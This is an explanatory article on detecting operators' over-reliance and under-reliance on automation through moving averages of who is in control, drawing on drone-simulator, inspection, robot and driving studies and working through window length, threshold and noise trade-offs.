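# Detecting over-reliance and under-reliance on automation with moving averages of operator behaviour

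## What miscalibrated reliance is and why it is detected from behaviour

When a person and an automated system can both do the same job, the person has to keep choosing which of them does it. People sometimes leave the system in control when they would do better themselves, or take over when the system would do better. Researchers in human factors, the study of how people work with machines, have built detectors to catch both errors during the job. The detectors average the operator's behaviour over the last few seconds or decisions and compare the result with an estimate of which of the two should be in control.

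In *Adaptive Trust Calibration in Human-AI Cooperation* (Okamura, 2020), people watched a simulated drone follow a marked course on autopilot and could take the controls at any moment. The autopilot's success rate was above 0.9 in clear weather. In a thunderstorm, its measurements of how far the drone had strayed from the centre line got worse, but it kept steering by them, so the drone wandered and the success rate fell to 0.69. People who flew the whole course by hand had a success rate of about 0.80 in both conditions. A person who left the autopilot on throughout was therefore right to do so in clear weather but not in the storm.

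### Reliance, trust and the two errors

Reliance is the behaviour of leaving all or part of a task to an automated system, and a log of the controls can record it. Lee and See, in *Trust in automation* (2004), define trust as the attitude that an agent will help a person reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and the person is vulnerable. Trust makes people more likely to rely on automation, but it does not determine whether they do. An operator who trusts an autopilot may still not use it, because there is no time to engage it or because engaging it takes more effort than it saves.

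Over-reliance and under-reliance both depend on two probabilities. P_A is the probability that the automation performs the task successfully under current conditions, and P_H is the probability that the operator performs it successfully manually under the same conditions. Over-reliance is leaving control to the automation when P_H is higher than P_A, and under-reliance is taking manual control when P_A is higher than P_H.

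Over-reliance and under-reliance are both defined relative to the operator's own success rate, so you can't identify them from the autopilot's record alone. An autopilot that succeeds 69% of the time is the wrong choice for someone who succeeds 80% of the time flying manually, but the right one for a beginner who succeeds 60% of the time. The comparison also requires that both the operator and the system can do the task. Okamura therefore excludes cars that need no driver, because a passenger who can only accept the ride or stop it has no success rate of their own (P_H) to compare with the car's.

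Lee and See use a different standard, in which trust is well calibrated when it matches what the automation can do, and overtrust is trust that exceeds it. The two standards can give different results. Suppose an operator in the storm rates the autopilot at 0.75, when the true figure is 0.69, and correctly rates her own flying at 0.80. She overtrusts the autopilot but still makes the right choice and takes the controls. Now suppose she correctly rates the autopilot at 0.69 but wrongly rates her own flying at 0.60. Her trust in the autopilot is well calibrated, but she over-relies on it because she underestimates herself.

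Okamura and Yamada (2020), in *Adaptive trust calibration for human-AI collaboration*, handle this by writing each error as two conditions that must hold together:

```
over-reliance:   (operator's estimate of P_A > operator's estimate of P_H)  and  (P_H > P_A)
under-reliance:  (operator's estimate of P_A < operator's estimate of P_H)  and  (P_H < P_A)
```

The first bracket in each line describes what the operator believes, and the second describes what is true. Beliefs are hard to measure, so Okamura and Yamada infer them from the operator's choices. If the operator leaves the system in control, they infer that the operator thinks the system is the better of the two, and if the operator takes over, they infer the opposite. That leaves only the second bracket to estimate, from knowledge of the system, the task and the conditions.

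The inference can be wrong. A driver may let the car drive itself because he wants to send a message, even though he knows he drives better than it does. Okamura acknowledges such cases and sketches an extension that weights outcomes by how much the person values them. Okamura and Yamada call the two errors over-trust and under-trust, but over-reliance is a safer term for what a detector can register, because this driver has left control to the car when he is the better driver, whatever he believes.

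### Why not ask the operator

Most research on trust in automation uses self-report, one of three kinds of measure that Kohn, de Visser and colleagues (2021) describe in *Measurement of Trust in Automation*. The other two are behavioural and physiological. One common self-report scale has twelve statements, each rated from one to seven, and another has twenty-five statements. Okamura gave his participants fifteen minutes to fly the drone's whole course. An operator who spent one of those minutes on a questionnaire would have to stop watching the drone, and the weather might change before they finished.

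Asking operators about their trust afterwards avoids the interruption, but their answers may be inaccurate. Okamura cites earlier work with robots in which ratings at the end of a session did not always match trust during it, and *From Trust in Automation to Trust in AI in Healthcare* (2025), a review of thirty years of research, lists recall bias among the weaknesses of questionnaires. Even an accurate answer would come too late to help with the flight it describes. Physiological measures such as gaze, heart rate and brain activity can follow a person from moment to moment, but they usually need special hardware, and Okamura considers their link to trust unsettled.

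Behaviour is easier to measure. The drone's software already has to track whether the autopilot or the operator is steering, so a detector can read this information many times a second without asking the operator any questions.

Behaviour does not always reveal trust. *A review of mathematical models of human trust in automation* (2023) describes reliance as a proxy for trust that generally correlates with it, though the strength of the correlation varies widely. *In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy* (2024) cites one study that found a strong relationship between what people report and what they do, and others in which the two did not match. *Psychophysiological markers of trust in automation* (2026) explains that two people can both choose to rely on a system, one because she thinks highly of it and the other despite thinking poorly of it, so their behaviour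 alone will not distinguish them.

This would be a serious defect in a detector of trust, but it matters much less in a detector of reliance. Whether the drone leaves the course depends on who is flying it, and the operator's private opinion matters only if it changes who is flying. *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (2026) likewise treats appropriate reliance as the main aim of human-factors research and trust as secondary. The literature still often blurs the two. *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (2026) observes that researchers measure calibrated trust and appropriate reliance in largely the same way, for instance by counting how often people follow a system's predictions, so a reported finding about "trust" may be a finding about behaviour.

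One limitation does carry over to reliance. Leaving the autopilot on requires no action, so an operator who has judged it sound produces the same record as one who has stopped looking at the screen. The detector can show that both are relying on the system, but it can't distinguish the operator who needs a reason to reconsider from the one who needs to start paying attention again.

### Why a reliability display may not be enough

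The older remedy is to show the operator continuously how well the system is doing. Okamura cites two findings that support it. In an experiment by Helldin and colleagues with 59 drivers in a simulated autonomous car, drivers who saw the car's level of uncertainty took control faster when they needed to. McGuirl and Sarter found that a continually updated confidence reading improved people's use of a decision aid.

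But a reading of the system's reliability gives the operator only P_A, and the choice also depends on P_H. An operator who has not touched the controls for several minutes has little recent evidence about P_H. Okamura and Yamada describe this as a trap, because people revise their judgement when they meet new evidence but often cannot get that evidence until they change what they are doing. For example, an operator who never takes over in the storm does not find out that taking over would have gone better.

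More information can also do harm. *Measuring and Understanding Trust Calibrations for Automated Systems* (Wischnewski, Krämer and Müller, 2023), a survey of 96 studies, cites an experiment in which people who could see more of a system's workings became worse at catching its mistakes, perhaps because they had too much to take in. In Okamura's own simulator, a permanent reliability indicator did not lead people to shift control when the weather worsened. The experiments with drivers suggest that displays can be useful, but these results are a reason to add a cue that appears only when the operator's behaviour looks wrong.

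### How the detector works

A moving average is the average of the most recent few values in a series, recalculated each time a new value arrives. Suppose that a program checks the drone once a second and writes 1 if the autopilot is in control and 0 if the operator is. With a window of three seconds, six readings give this:

| Second | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| In control (1 = autopilot, 0 = operator) | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
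| Average of the last three readings | – | – | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0.33 |

The raw readings switch three times, but the average crosses one half only once, at the fifth second, when manual control has begun to predominate. A single touch on the controls in the third second, which might have been a small correction or a slip, does not change the result. Averaging adds some delay, because the average cannot cross one half until enough new readings have come in.

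The average in the bottom row is the automation share, the part of the window in which the system was in control. The rest of the detector is a loop around it:

1. Sample who is in control.
2. Average the samples over the window. If the automation share is above a threshold, class the operator as relying on the system; otherwise class the operator as flying manually.
3. Compare this with the benchmark, which is the detector's estimate of whether P_A or P_H is higher at the moment.
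4. If the two disagree, show the operator a cue, and carry on sampling.

During the storm, the benchmark favours the operator, so the detector reports over-reliance if the automation share stays high. When the sky clears, the benchmark favours the automation again, and the detector reports under-reliance if the operator keeps steering by hand.

In the drone simulator, Okamura and Yamada's trust calibration cue was a short message that the current choice of automatic or manual control might not be appropriate. The cue carries no data about the system. Okamura worded it indirectly so that people would think again instead of simply obeying. He also wanted it to reach the operator through a different channel from the reliability display, because he reasoned that someone who has misjudged the system is probably already having difficulty with that display.

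A program whose benchmark is good enough to criticise the operator could also switch control itself, but Okamura leaves the final choice to the person because the person is responsible for the outcome. Cues are also less risky than automatic switching because the benchmark is an estimate. When it is wrong, a cue only makes the operator think for a moment, whereas an automatic switch gives control of the drone to the worse pilot.

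### Where the idea came from

The idea that people choose between manual and automatic control by comparing the two goes back to experiments on industrial control. In *Trust, control strategies and allocation of function in human-machine systems* (1992), Lee and Moray proposed a model in which the choice depends on the operator's trust in the automatic controllers and self-confidence in running the system by hand. Okamura and Yamada in effect reverse this model in their detector, inferring these attitudes from the operator's choice.

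In a reliance detector, a moving average is the mean of an operator's recent behaviour, and calculating it requires no ratings from the operator. The term also appears in this early work with a different meaning. In Lee (1992), *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation*, people ran a simulated pasteurization plant and rated their trust and self-confidence as they went. Lee then fitted an autoregressive moving-average model, a standard tool for data collected over time, which predicts the next value in a series partly from earlier values and partly from a weighted sum of recent random shocks that it failed to predict. Statisticians call that weighted sum the moving average. Lee's model, which required the ratings as input and allowed for each person's own bias, accounted for between 60.9% and 86.5% of the variation in how much people used the plant's three automatic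 controllers.

In *Humans and Automation* (1997), Parasuraman and Riley called over-reliance "misuse" and the neglect or underuse of automation "disuse", terms that much of the field still uses. They traced disuse largely to false alarms, which often occur because designers ignore how rare the alarming condition is. The detector could have the same problem, since its cue is also an alarm and operators may learn to ignore it if it appears too often without cause.

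Lee and See's review tied both errors to calibration and gave an example of each. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* failed to intervene when its automated navigation malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Some paper-mill operators, by contrast, rejected automatic controllers and lost much of their benefit. Lee and See also introduced temporal specificity, the degree to which a person's trust follows changes in the automation from moment to moment. The operator in the storm lacks temporal specificity because his trust matches the autopilot's long record but not its performance over the last two minutes.

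Earlier researchers mostly wanted to explain reliance or to prevent mistakes about it. Okamura and Yamada wanted to detect the mistakes as they happened, and published a first version of the idea in 2018. Their 2020 article applied it to a series of separate inspection decisions, and Okamura's dissertation of the same year extended it to continuous flight. Wischnewski and colleagues later suggested something similar in their survey, that when a person works alongside an automated aid, too little or too much engagement with it might be a good signal for when to intervene.

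## Turning operator inputs into a measure of reliance

Reliance is easy to record when a task consists of separate decisions. The operator either delegates each decision to the system or makes it personally, and a program records one value. Flying is harder to record because control can change hands at any moment, sometimes for less than two seconds. A designer has to choose how often to check who is in control and how long one touch of the controls counts as manual control. The measured reliance depends on these choices as well as on what the operator does.

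### From key press to automation share

Okamura's participants flew the simulated drone in a web browser, along a course ten kilometres long and 10.4 metres wide. The autopilot adjusted the drone's heading and pitch to keep it near the centre line. It was a PID controller, a common type of feedback controller that calculates each correction from the present error, its accumulation over time and how fast it is changing. "Manual control" in this task means steering with the left and right cursor keys, because participants could override only the heading. The autopilot always controlled the pitch, and the drone could not roll, which made it easier to fly.

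Pressing either key gave the participant control for 1.5 seconds. A participant who pressed again within that time kept control, and otherwise the autopilot resumed. Every 0.12 seconds, the program recorded a 1 if the autopilot was in control and a 0 if the participant was. It then averaged the last 100 readings, which cover 12 seconds, a length that Okamura chose to suit the shape of the course. In symbols:

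```
B_t = (b_(t-w+1) + b_(t-w+2) + ... + b_t) / w
```

Here b_i is the reading at time step i, w is the number of readings in the window, and B_t is the automation share at time step t. A threshold, K, turns the share into a label:

```
B_t > K      the operator is relying on the autopilot
otherwise    the operator is flying manually
```

Okamura set K to 0.5, so a participant counted as relying on the autopilot if at least 51 of the last 100 readings were automatic, and as flying manually otherwise.

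The dissertation's version of the formula sums the w + 1 readings from t − w to t but divides by w. With w = 100, a participant who never touched the keys would have an automation share of 101/100, or 1.01. This makes almost no difference in practice, because 51 automatic readings out of 101 are enough to pass the threshold whether the program divides by 100 or by 101. It would matter with a short window. If w were 3, an operator who had used the automation for two of the four readings would score 0.67 instead of 0.5 and would count as relying on it. Okamura's listing of the algorithm calls a moving-average function with a window of 100, so the extra reading may exist only in the printed formula.

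The threshold also discards information, because a participant with 51 automatic readings gets the same label as one who has not touched the keys for a minute. After an earlier experiment that used the same kind of yes-or-no rule, Okamura suggested that a future detector could instead report a probability of over-trust or under-trust, depending on how badly the person's trust was calibrated.

### How the controls shape the measure

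Touching a key for even a tenth of a second puts a participant in control for 1.5 seconds, so someone who taps once every three seconds is in control half the time. The table gives the manual-control ratio for several tapping rates, with the simulator's 1.5-second hold and with a hypothetical half-second hold.

| Time between taps | Manual-control ratio with a 1.5-second hold | Manual-control ratio with a 0.5-second hold |
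|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 100% | 50% |
| 2 seconds | 75% | 25% |
| 3 seconds | 50% | 17% |
| 4 seconds | 38% | 13% |
| 6 seconds | 25% | 8% |

An operator might tap every two seconds in clear weather, when the autopilot flies better than the operator. With the longer hold, the detector classes this operator as flying manually and reports under-reliance. The same taps give an automation share of 0.75 with the shorter hold, and the detector reports nothing.

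The ratio accurately records who had control, because the autopilot stops steering for the whole 1.5 seconds. It less accurately reflects how much control the person wanted, because a participant who only meant to nudge the drone back towards the centre line cannot take control for less than 1.5 seconds.

An operator who taps every three seconds is almost exactly on the threshold. Three seconds is 25 readings, and the hold covers 12 or 13 of them, depending on where the tap falls between two readings. Over a full window, the automation share is 0.52 or 0.48, so two people tapping in the same rhythm could get opposite labels. Real tapping is less regular, and an operator who makes frequent small corrections will probably cross the threshold repeatedly.

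The spacing of the taps matters more than their number. Four taps spread evenly over a 12-second window give six seconds of manual control, or half the window, while four taps within one second give only about 2.5 seconds, or 21%, because each tap restarts a hold that is already running. The hold also means that 100 readings contain less evidence than 100 independent readings would, since a window has room for only eight holds end to end.

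The controls can also bias the measure in the other direction. The cursor keys both claim control and turn the drone, and after 1.5 seconds without a key press, the autopilot regains control and the program records 1s. A participant who wants to fly a straight stretch manually therefore has to keep pressing left or right, and every press risks turning a drone that was already pointing the right way.

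A threshold of 0.5 therefore has no fixed meaning outside the interface it was set for. A designer who changes the hold should also reconsider K, and could test how much the two values matter by running the logged key presses through the detector with several values of each. The replay would be only a rough guide, because people would presumably tap differently if the drone responded differently.

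Other measures of reliance have the same weakness. In *Trust During Robot-Assisted Navigation* (Mason, Nagabandi and colleagues, 2012), 12 people drove a small robot through a maze of one-way paths while a tablet on the robot recommended which way to go. They ignored only 38 of 514 directions, about 7%. But whenever someone left the recommended path, the next directions started from the new position, so a person who rejected a whole route might register only one refusal. Mason and colleagues acknowledge that this makes the figure low.

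### From behaviour to belief

The automation share describes who was steering. To call the result over-trust or under-trust, Okamura has to infer from it whether operators think they or the automation are the better pilot. This inference has some support in earlier work, including Lee and Moray's model and a finding by Maehigashi and colleagues that people choose between automatic and manual versions of a task according to how well they think they perform manually. It also depends on Okamura's explicit assumption that people act rationally and deterministically on their estimates of performance. Okamura and Yamada (2020), reporting the same navigation task in *IEEE Access*, call their formal definition of miscalibrated trust a "trust equation".

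Recent evidence from real roads partly supports the inference. Wang and Zhou (2026), in *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving*, collected 16,446 recordings of drivers taking over from driver-assistance systems that control both speed and steering under the driver's supervision. They modelled how drivers braked after taking over behind another car. For periods when the system was still driving, they used the model to simulate one second of human driving from the same starting point. They then calculated looming, the speed at which the gap to the car ahead is closing relative to the size of the gap, for both the system and the simulated human. The more the system's looming exceeded the simulated human's, the more likely the driver was to disengage the system soon afterwards.

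Drivers tended to take over when the car closed in more aggressively than a person would, which is roughly what the inference predicts. This is only an association, though, and the model represents drivers in general, not what each driver believed about their own skill.

The same recordings also contain many takeovers that are weak evidence of what the driver believes about the system. Wang and Zhou kept only 6,206 of the 16,446 for their analysis of behaviour, leaving out cases in which the driver was turning, changing lanes or stopping at a red light, and cases in which the situation was unclear. A driver who takes the wheel to leave the motorway may trust the system's lane keeping as much as before, so a detector that counted every takeover as a loss of confidence would misjudge this driver at each exit.

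The drone task avoids this problem because everyone had to follow the same course to the same goal. But the inference is still doubtful for many of Okamura's participants. In a questionnaire after the flight, 40% said they had taken over when they thought the drone was about to leave the course. Such a person may believe that the autopilot is the better pilot overall and still take over before a bend in case it fails there. With the 1.5-second hold, four well-spaced corrections of this kind fill half a window, and the detector may then classify the participant as thinking the autopilot is the worse pilot.

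Okamura takes these answers as a sign that the drone's visible behaviour affected trust more than the reliability indicator did. That is plausible, but ordinary caution would produce the same key presses. The simulator also measures cross-track error, the drone's distance from the centre line, which could help separate the two explanations. If participants took over mainly when the drone was near the edge of the course, caution would be the more likely reason. If they took over just as often when the drone was well inside it, they probably distrusted the autopilot more generally.

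Several other influences raise the automation share without improving operators' opinion of the system. Some operators want to do something else. Okamura cites a study by Large and colleagues in which people in a simulated self-driving car read books, watched films and browsed the web. Biros and colleagues found that users of an automated decision aid relied on it more when their workload was high, whatever their level of trust. Other drivers lower the share because they enjoy driving and will take the wheel from a system they know is better. In zones that prohibit automated driving, drivers have no choice, so their behaviour cannot show what they prefer. Okamura's extension for weighting outcomes is meant to handle these cases.

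Okamura gave the drone participants no second task and names this as a limitation. Their only stated aim was to fly the course accurately, so the experiment was an unusually favourable setting for inferring reliance. Reliance would be much harder to infer in a driver with a phone, a deadline and a dislike of motorways.

A high automation share also doesn't show whether the operator could take over. *Human-Aware Agentic Driving* (2026) distinguishes reported trust, the intention to delegate, actual use and understanding of the system's limits. It treats readiness as separate from these, because a person can willingly hand over control and then be unable to resume it. This matters for comparing P_A with P_H as well as for inferring the operator's state of mind. Someone who has been watching a film for ten minutes may drive much worse for the next few seconds than their usual success rate suggests.

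These objections also limit what a cue can achieve. A cue can help an operator who has misjudged the autopilot, but it may not help a driver who lets the car drive so that he can finish a text message, because he may already know that he drives better than the car does.

### Warnings and mode switches

A detector could look at when people stop relying on a system, instead of measuring how much they rely on it. Kaniarasu, Steinfeld and colleagues (2012) tried this in *Potential Measures for Detecting Trust Changes*, using data from an experiment that Desai, Medvedev and colleagues (2012) reported in *Effects of changing reliability on trust of robot systems*. Participants drove a real robot through a slalom course as quickly as possible while also working on a secondary task. They could switch between an autonomous mode, in which the robot drove itself, and a shared mode, in which they drove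 with some protection against collisions. The experimenters programmed the robot to turn the wrong way at certain places early, midway or late in the run. After each navigation error, an audio message gave the number of wrong turns so far and the penalty for them.

Desai and colleagues found that drops in the robot's reliability affected participants' trust, as well as when and how often they switched modes. Trust was more strongly related to the participants' own actions than to the robot's performance, which is a problem for any detector designed on the assumption that trust follows reliability.

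Kaniarasu and colleagues examined two signals that a robot could track without asking the operator anything: the time between the latest warning and a change of mode, and the number of warnings since the last change. Participants changed mode 400 times in the three conditions with reliability drops, but only 39 of these changes followed a warning, with similar shares in each condition (8.8% to 11.7%). A detector that used only responses to warnings to identify a loss of trust would therefore exclude about nine in ten mode changes.

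For switches that followed a warning, people who had received more warnings tended to trust the robot less (correlation of −0.40) and react more slowly to the latest warning (0.475). Yet they also tended to spend more of the run in full autonomy (0.42), so greater reliance on the robot did not imply greater trust in it.

Kaniarasu and colleagues suggest that when a system keeps failing, people cannot tell its mistakes from their own and settle for the easier way of controlling it. A simpler explanation is the experiment's design. The experimenters deliberately made the workload high so that participants would need the autonomous mode to finish in time, and people can depend on a robot under those conditions without thinking highly of it. How the warnings were counted may also contribute, because the count reset only when the participant changed mode, so someone who stayed in autonomous mode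 through several errors would build up a high count.

The correlation between trust and time spent in autonomy would test Okamura's inference most directly. Kaniarasu and colleagues included both variables in their analysis but do not list this correlation among the significant ones. With so few warned switches, they could easily have missed a moderate relationship, so the result is weak evidence against the inference. It does not support using the automation share as a proxy for trust.

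The trust ratings are also a problem because participants gave them only at the end of each run. Desai, Kaniarasu and colleagues (2013), in *Impact of robot failures and feedback on real-time trust*, point out that such ratings may give too much weight to the beginning and end of the run. The correlation of −0.40 is therefore between warnings and a person's later summary of the run, not their trust at the moment they switched.

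The reaction times are also hard to interpret. In the warned switches, people took longest to leave autonomy when reliability fell early in the run. Kaniarasu and colleagues take this to mean that new users are slow to notice a problem. But they also cite the original team's analysis of switching, in which people took twice as long to leave autonomy after a drop in the middle of the run as after an early one. The two analyses may cover different sets of switches. Until someone reconciles them, a slow reaction is an uncertain sign of either trust or distrust.

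### Steering torque, hands and gaze

A car can provide much richer signals than two cursor keys. George, Suryana and colleagues (2026), in *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control*, tested two ways of sharing the steering in a driving simulator. In one, traded control, a driver who applied more than 0.2 newton metres of torque to the wheel took full control. The automation began to regain control once the torque had stayed below that level for more than a second. This delay has a similar side effect to the drone's 1.5-second hold, because a driver who nudges the wheel for half a second every three seconds will be in control for at least half the time.

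In haptic shared control, the driver and the automation apply torque to the wheel at the same time. Because neither has sole control, a detector would need a graded measure rather than a 1 or a 0. This could be, for example, the driver's share of the steering torque or how strongly the two torques oppose each other.

The results suggest that the opposition between the driver's and the automation's torques is worth recording. The 24 participants overtook slower traffic on a rural road, and in every automated run the car steered towards a motorcyclist without warning, so the driver had to intervene. Drivers were less likely to feel that the car understood their intentions when their steering conflicted more with the automation's. Recording only whether drivers took over, as a series of 1s and 0s, would miss this conflict. The participants were all aged 23 to 36 and came from one university's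 community, and George and colleagues treat the findings as preliminary evidence for their method.

The recorded time of a takeover also depends on which signal is used. In the drone simulator, the key press ends automatic steering, so the operator's action and the change of control happen together. In a car, the driver can act before the system disengages, which Wang and Zhou found in 65.6% of takeovers involving braking or steering. A detector that checks only whether the system is switched on will therefore often register the takeover late. One that reads the pedals and steering torque could register it sooner, but with more false detections, because a driver may touch a pedal or the wheel without meaning to take over.

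Wang and Zhou also filtered out brief changes of state. They ignored interruptions in automation of less than a second and counted a takeover only if the system had stayed on, and then off, for a minimum time. These rules smooth the record much as the drone's hold does, but they apply only to the stored data, so an analyst can change them without changing how the car behaves. This makes it easier to separate the driver's habits from the effects of the interface.

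Cameras can also track the driver's hands. *Driver-Net* (2025) describes a system in a driving simulator at the University of Leeds, in which a camera behind the driver's shoulder detects whether one or both hands are on the wheel. If a hand is elsewhere, such as on the gear lever or the infotainment controls, the system records where it is and for how long. This could distinguish a driver who lets the car steer but keeps both hands ready on the wheel from one who lets it steer with both hands off the wheel.

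Whether taking hands off the wheel indicates over-reliance depends on the car. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026) describes systems that allow hands-free driving within set conditions, for example on divided highways with clear lane markings. A driver who lets go of the wheel in those conditions is using the system as its designers intended. If the system wrongly classifies a road as meeting the conditions, it may signal that drivers can let go when they still need to steer. A driver who did so would be over-relying on the car, but mainly because of that signal.

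An attentive operator and an inattentive one can produce the same record of control, and gaze may help distinguish them. In the simulator study *The Dynamics of Attention across Automated and Manual Driving Modes* (2026), participants with higher trust looked at a tablet sooner when the car was driving itself and took longer to look at the central mirror. Okamura cites an earlier finding by Hergeth and colleagues that people who trusted automation more checked on it less often. The project behind the slalom experiments reported on the grants website Grantome that operators trusted the robot more when they were less aware of its situation.

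These are relationships between averages, so they do not show when a particular driver has looked away for too long. Gaze could still be useful alongside the automation share. If the share is high and the operator has barely looked at the road, a cue should first direct their attention back to it, because they cannot yet judge whether they or the automation should be driving.

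## How the length of the window trades speed against noise

A longer window reduces false alarms by making the moving average less sensitive to stray touches of the controls, but it also delays the detection of real changes. Simple arithmetic gives the approximate size of both effects.

### Detection delay

Suppose that an operator has been leaving the autopilot in control for a share p0 of the time and abruptly changes to a share p1. After t seconds, a window of w seconds contains t seconds of the new behaviour and w − t seconds of the old. The expected automation share is therefore:

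```
B = [(w - t) × p0 + t × p1] / w = p0 + (t / w) × (p1 - p0)
```

The operator's label changes when B reaches the threshold, K. Setting B equal to K and solving for t gives the detection delay:

```
delay = w × (K - p0) / (p1 - p0)
```

Okamura's drone detector has a 12-second window and a threshold of 0.5. If an operator switches completely from manual flying to the autopilot, the moving average crosses the threshold after 6 seconds. If the operator's share of time on autopilot rises from 0.1 to 0.8, the crossing takes 12 × 0.4 / 0.7, or about 6.9 seconds.

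The delay is longer when the new behaviour is only just past the threshold. A change from 0 to 0.6 takes 10 seconds to register, and a change from 0 to 0.45 registers only by chance. The delay also depends on the starting point. An operator who starts at 0.4 and then stops steering altogether crosses the threshold in only 2 seconds.

A drone can fly off this course in less than six seconds. Participants had 15 minutes to fly ten kilometres, so anyone who finished in time averaged at least 11 metres per second. At that speed, a drone that starts on the centre line of a straight stretch and heads five degrees to one side leaves the 10.4-metre-wide course in about 5.4 seconds.

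A designer who worries more about one error than the other can move the threshold instead of shortening the window. With K at 0.3, the detector registers a complete switch to the autopilot after 3.6 seconds and a complete switch to manual control after 8.4 seconds. However, it now classes someone who steers 60% of the time as relying on the autopilot.

### Noise

Even if an operator's habits stay the same, the automation share varies from one window to the next. The standard error measures how far the share in a window typically is from the operator's long-run share, p. For n independent readings, it is:

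```
standard error = square root of [p × (1 - p) / n]
```

The drone readings are not independent, because of the 1.5-second hold. If the operator decided afresh every 1.5 seconds who should steer, a 12-second window would contain only eight independent blocks. With p at 0.5, the standard error would then be about 0.18, compared with 0.05 for 100 independent readings.

Sampling more often does not reduce the standard error. A program that checked the controls every 0.06 seconds would collect 200 readings in 12 seconds, but they would still come from the same eight blocks. The true standard error may well be higher than 0.18, because people often steer, or leave the autopilot alone, for longer than 1.5 seconds at a time. If blocks typically lasted six seconds, the window would hold two of them and the standard error would be about 0.35.

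The next table compares several window lengths, with K at 0.5 and blocks of 1.5 seconds. An operator who leaves the autopilot in control 70% of the time should count as relying on it. The last column gives the share of the time the detector would instead class this operator as flying manually.

| Window | Delay for a complete switch | Delay for a change from 0.1 to 0.8 | Standard error, independent readings | Standard error, 1.5-second blocks | Time with the wrong label |
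|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 s | 1.5 s | 1.7 s | 0.10 | 0.35 | 36% |
| 6 s | 3 s | 3.4 s | 0.07 | 0.25 | 26% |
| 12 s | 6 s | 6.9 s | 0.05 | 0.18 | 15% |
| 24 s | 12 s | 13.7 s | 0.04 | 0.13 | 6% |
| 48 s | 24 s | 27.4 s | 0.03 | 0.09 | 1% |

The delay grows in proportion to the length of the window, but the standard error falls only with the square root of that length. Halving the noise therefore requires a window four times as long, which quadruples the delay.

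In clear weather, the wrong label in the last column produces a false report of under-reliance. Each weather period covered a third of the course, or up to about five minutes of flying. With a 12-second window, the operator in the example would be falsely reported as under-reliant for about 44 seconds of a five-minute clear period. These seconds would come in stretches, because two successive windows share 99 of their 100 readings, so a short delay before showing the cue would remove only some of the false alarms.

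The calculation assumes that operators take control at random. Real operators are probably steadier on straight stretches and busier in bends, so the percentages are only a rough guide.

### Why 12 seconds and why three decisions

Okamura gives one short reason for each window. He chose a 12-second window to suit the changes in the drone's trajectory on the prepared course. In a separate task, people inspected a series of checkpoints, and the weather changed after every eight. He used a window of three decisions there so that the detector could capture changes of behaviour within each weather period.

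Both reasons concern how quickly the task changes, which limits how long a window can usefully be, but they leave out noise, which limits how short it can be. The standard error of 0.18 suggests that 12 seconds is rather short for a control with a 1.5-second hold.

The bends are a better reason than the weather for using a 12-second window. An operator may sensibly leave the autopilot on along a straight and take over for a difficult curve, and a one-minute window would average the two together and hide the difference. The weather alone would have allowed a longer window. If each weather period lasted five minutes, a one-minute window would register a complete switch after 30 seconds, a tenth of the period, and would reduce the standard error to about 0.08.

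The inspection task allowed less time for detection, because three decisions are more than a third of an eight-decision period. A window of six or seven decisions would have left the detector almost no time to act before the weather changed again.

Some tasks are too fast for a moving average. Suppose a car's lane keeping becomes unreliable for ten seconds in a tunnel. A detector that needed six seconds of evidence that the driver was over-relying on the lane keeping would leave the driver four seconds to read the cue, decide and take the wheel. A warning at the tunnel entrance would be more useful.

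### The three-decision rule

In the inspection task, participants looked for potholes in images of the road. At each checkpoint, they chose automatic or manual inspection, and a detector compared the choice with the benchmark. Okamura and Yamada call their method a simple moving average over three checkpoints, but the algorithm that they print is more specific:

```
mismatch at checkpoint i:   the operator chooses automation while P_H > P_A
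show a cue at i if:         there is a mismatch at i
                            and at least one mismatch at i - 1 or i - 2
```

The rule cannot produce a cue at the first two checkpoints. After that, it can do so only if the latest choice and at least one of the previous two were wrong.

Suppose that an operator wrongly chooses automation with probability p at each checkpoint, independently of earlier choices. The chance of a mismatch now is p, and the chance of at least one in the previous two decisions is 1 − (1 − p)². The detector therefore flags this share of decisions:

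```
flagged share = p × [1 - (1 - p)²]
```

For an operator who errs 20% of the time, this is 0.2 × 0.36, or 7.2%. A rule that reacted to every mismatch would flag 20% of checkpoints. The table also gives figures for a plain majority rule, which flags any checkpoint where two of the last three choices were wrong.

| Chance of a wrong choice | Decisions flagged by the printed rule | Decisions flagged by a majority rule | Average number of decisions before the printed rule's first cue |
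|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.9% | 2.8% | 63 |
| 20% | 7.2% | 10.4% | 19 |
| 30% | 15.3% | 21.6% | 10 |
| 50% | 37.5% | 50.0% | 4.7 |
| 80% | 76.8% | 89.6% | 2.6 |
| 100% | 100% | 100% | 2 |

As a designer would want, the rule seldom shows a cue to someone who errs occasionally, but shows one at the second wrong choice to someone who keeps choosing automation in the storm. Over eight decisions in bad weather, an operator with a 20% error rate has a 33% chance of seeing at least one cue, compared with 83% if every mismatch produced one.

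The majority rule flags more decisions because it also counts the sequence wrong, wrong, right. The operator in that sequence has just corrected the mistake, so a cue would come across as criticism of the correction. Okamura and Yamada avoid this by requiring the latest choice to be wrong.

Real errors are unlikely to be independent. A person who has misjudged the automatic inspection will probably choose it several times in a row, so the rule will flag more errors than the table shows. This helps to detect miscalibrated reliance, because a run of wrong choices is better evidence of a misjudgement than the same number of scattered slips.

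Okamura later extended the rule to under-reliance by keeping a separate list of mismatches for each type of error. If an operator wrongly uses automation at the last checkpoint of a storm and wrongly inspects by hand at the first checkpoint after it, the two mistakes together do not trigger a cue.

It is less clear when the first cue appeared in the original experiment. It may have come at the second, third or fourth decision in the storm, which began after the sixth checkpoint. The printed rule could produce a cue at the eighth checkpoint. Okamura and Yamada write that no cues appeared from the seventh checkpoint to the ninth because the window covered three checkpoints, but their table of cue rates shows that between 48% and 78% of the participants in each cue group received one at the ninth.

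Each extra decision mattered because the experimenters expected an automatic inspection and the flight to the next checkpoint to take ten seconds each. The cue also appeared just after the participant pressed the button, too late to affect that choice. Even if the program followed the printed rule exactly, a participant who always relied on the automation would do two inspections the wrong way before a cue could influence the third.

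### Averaging behaviour or counting mismatches

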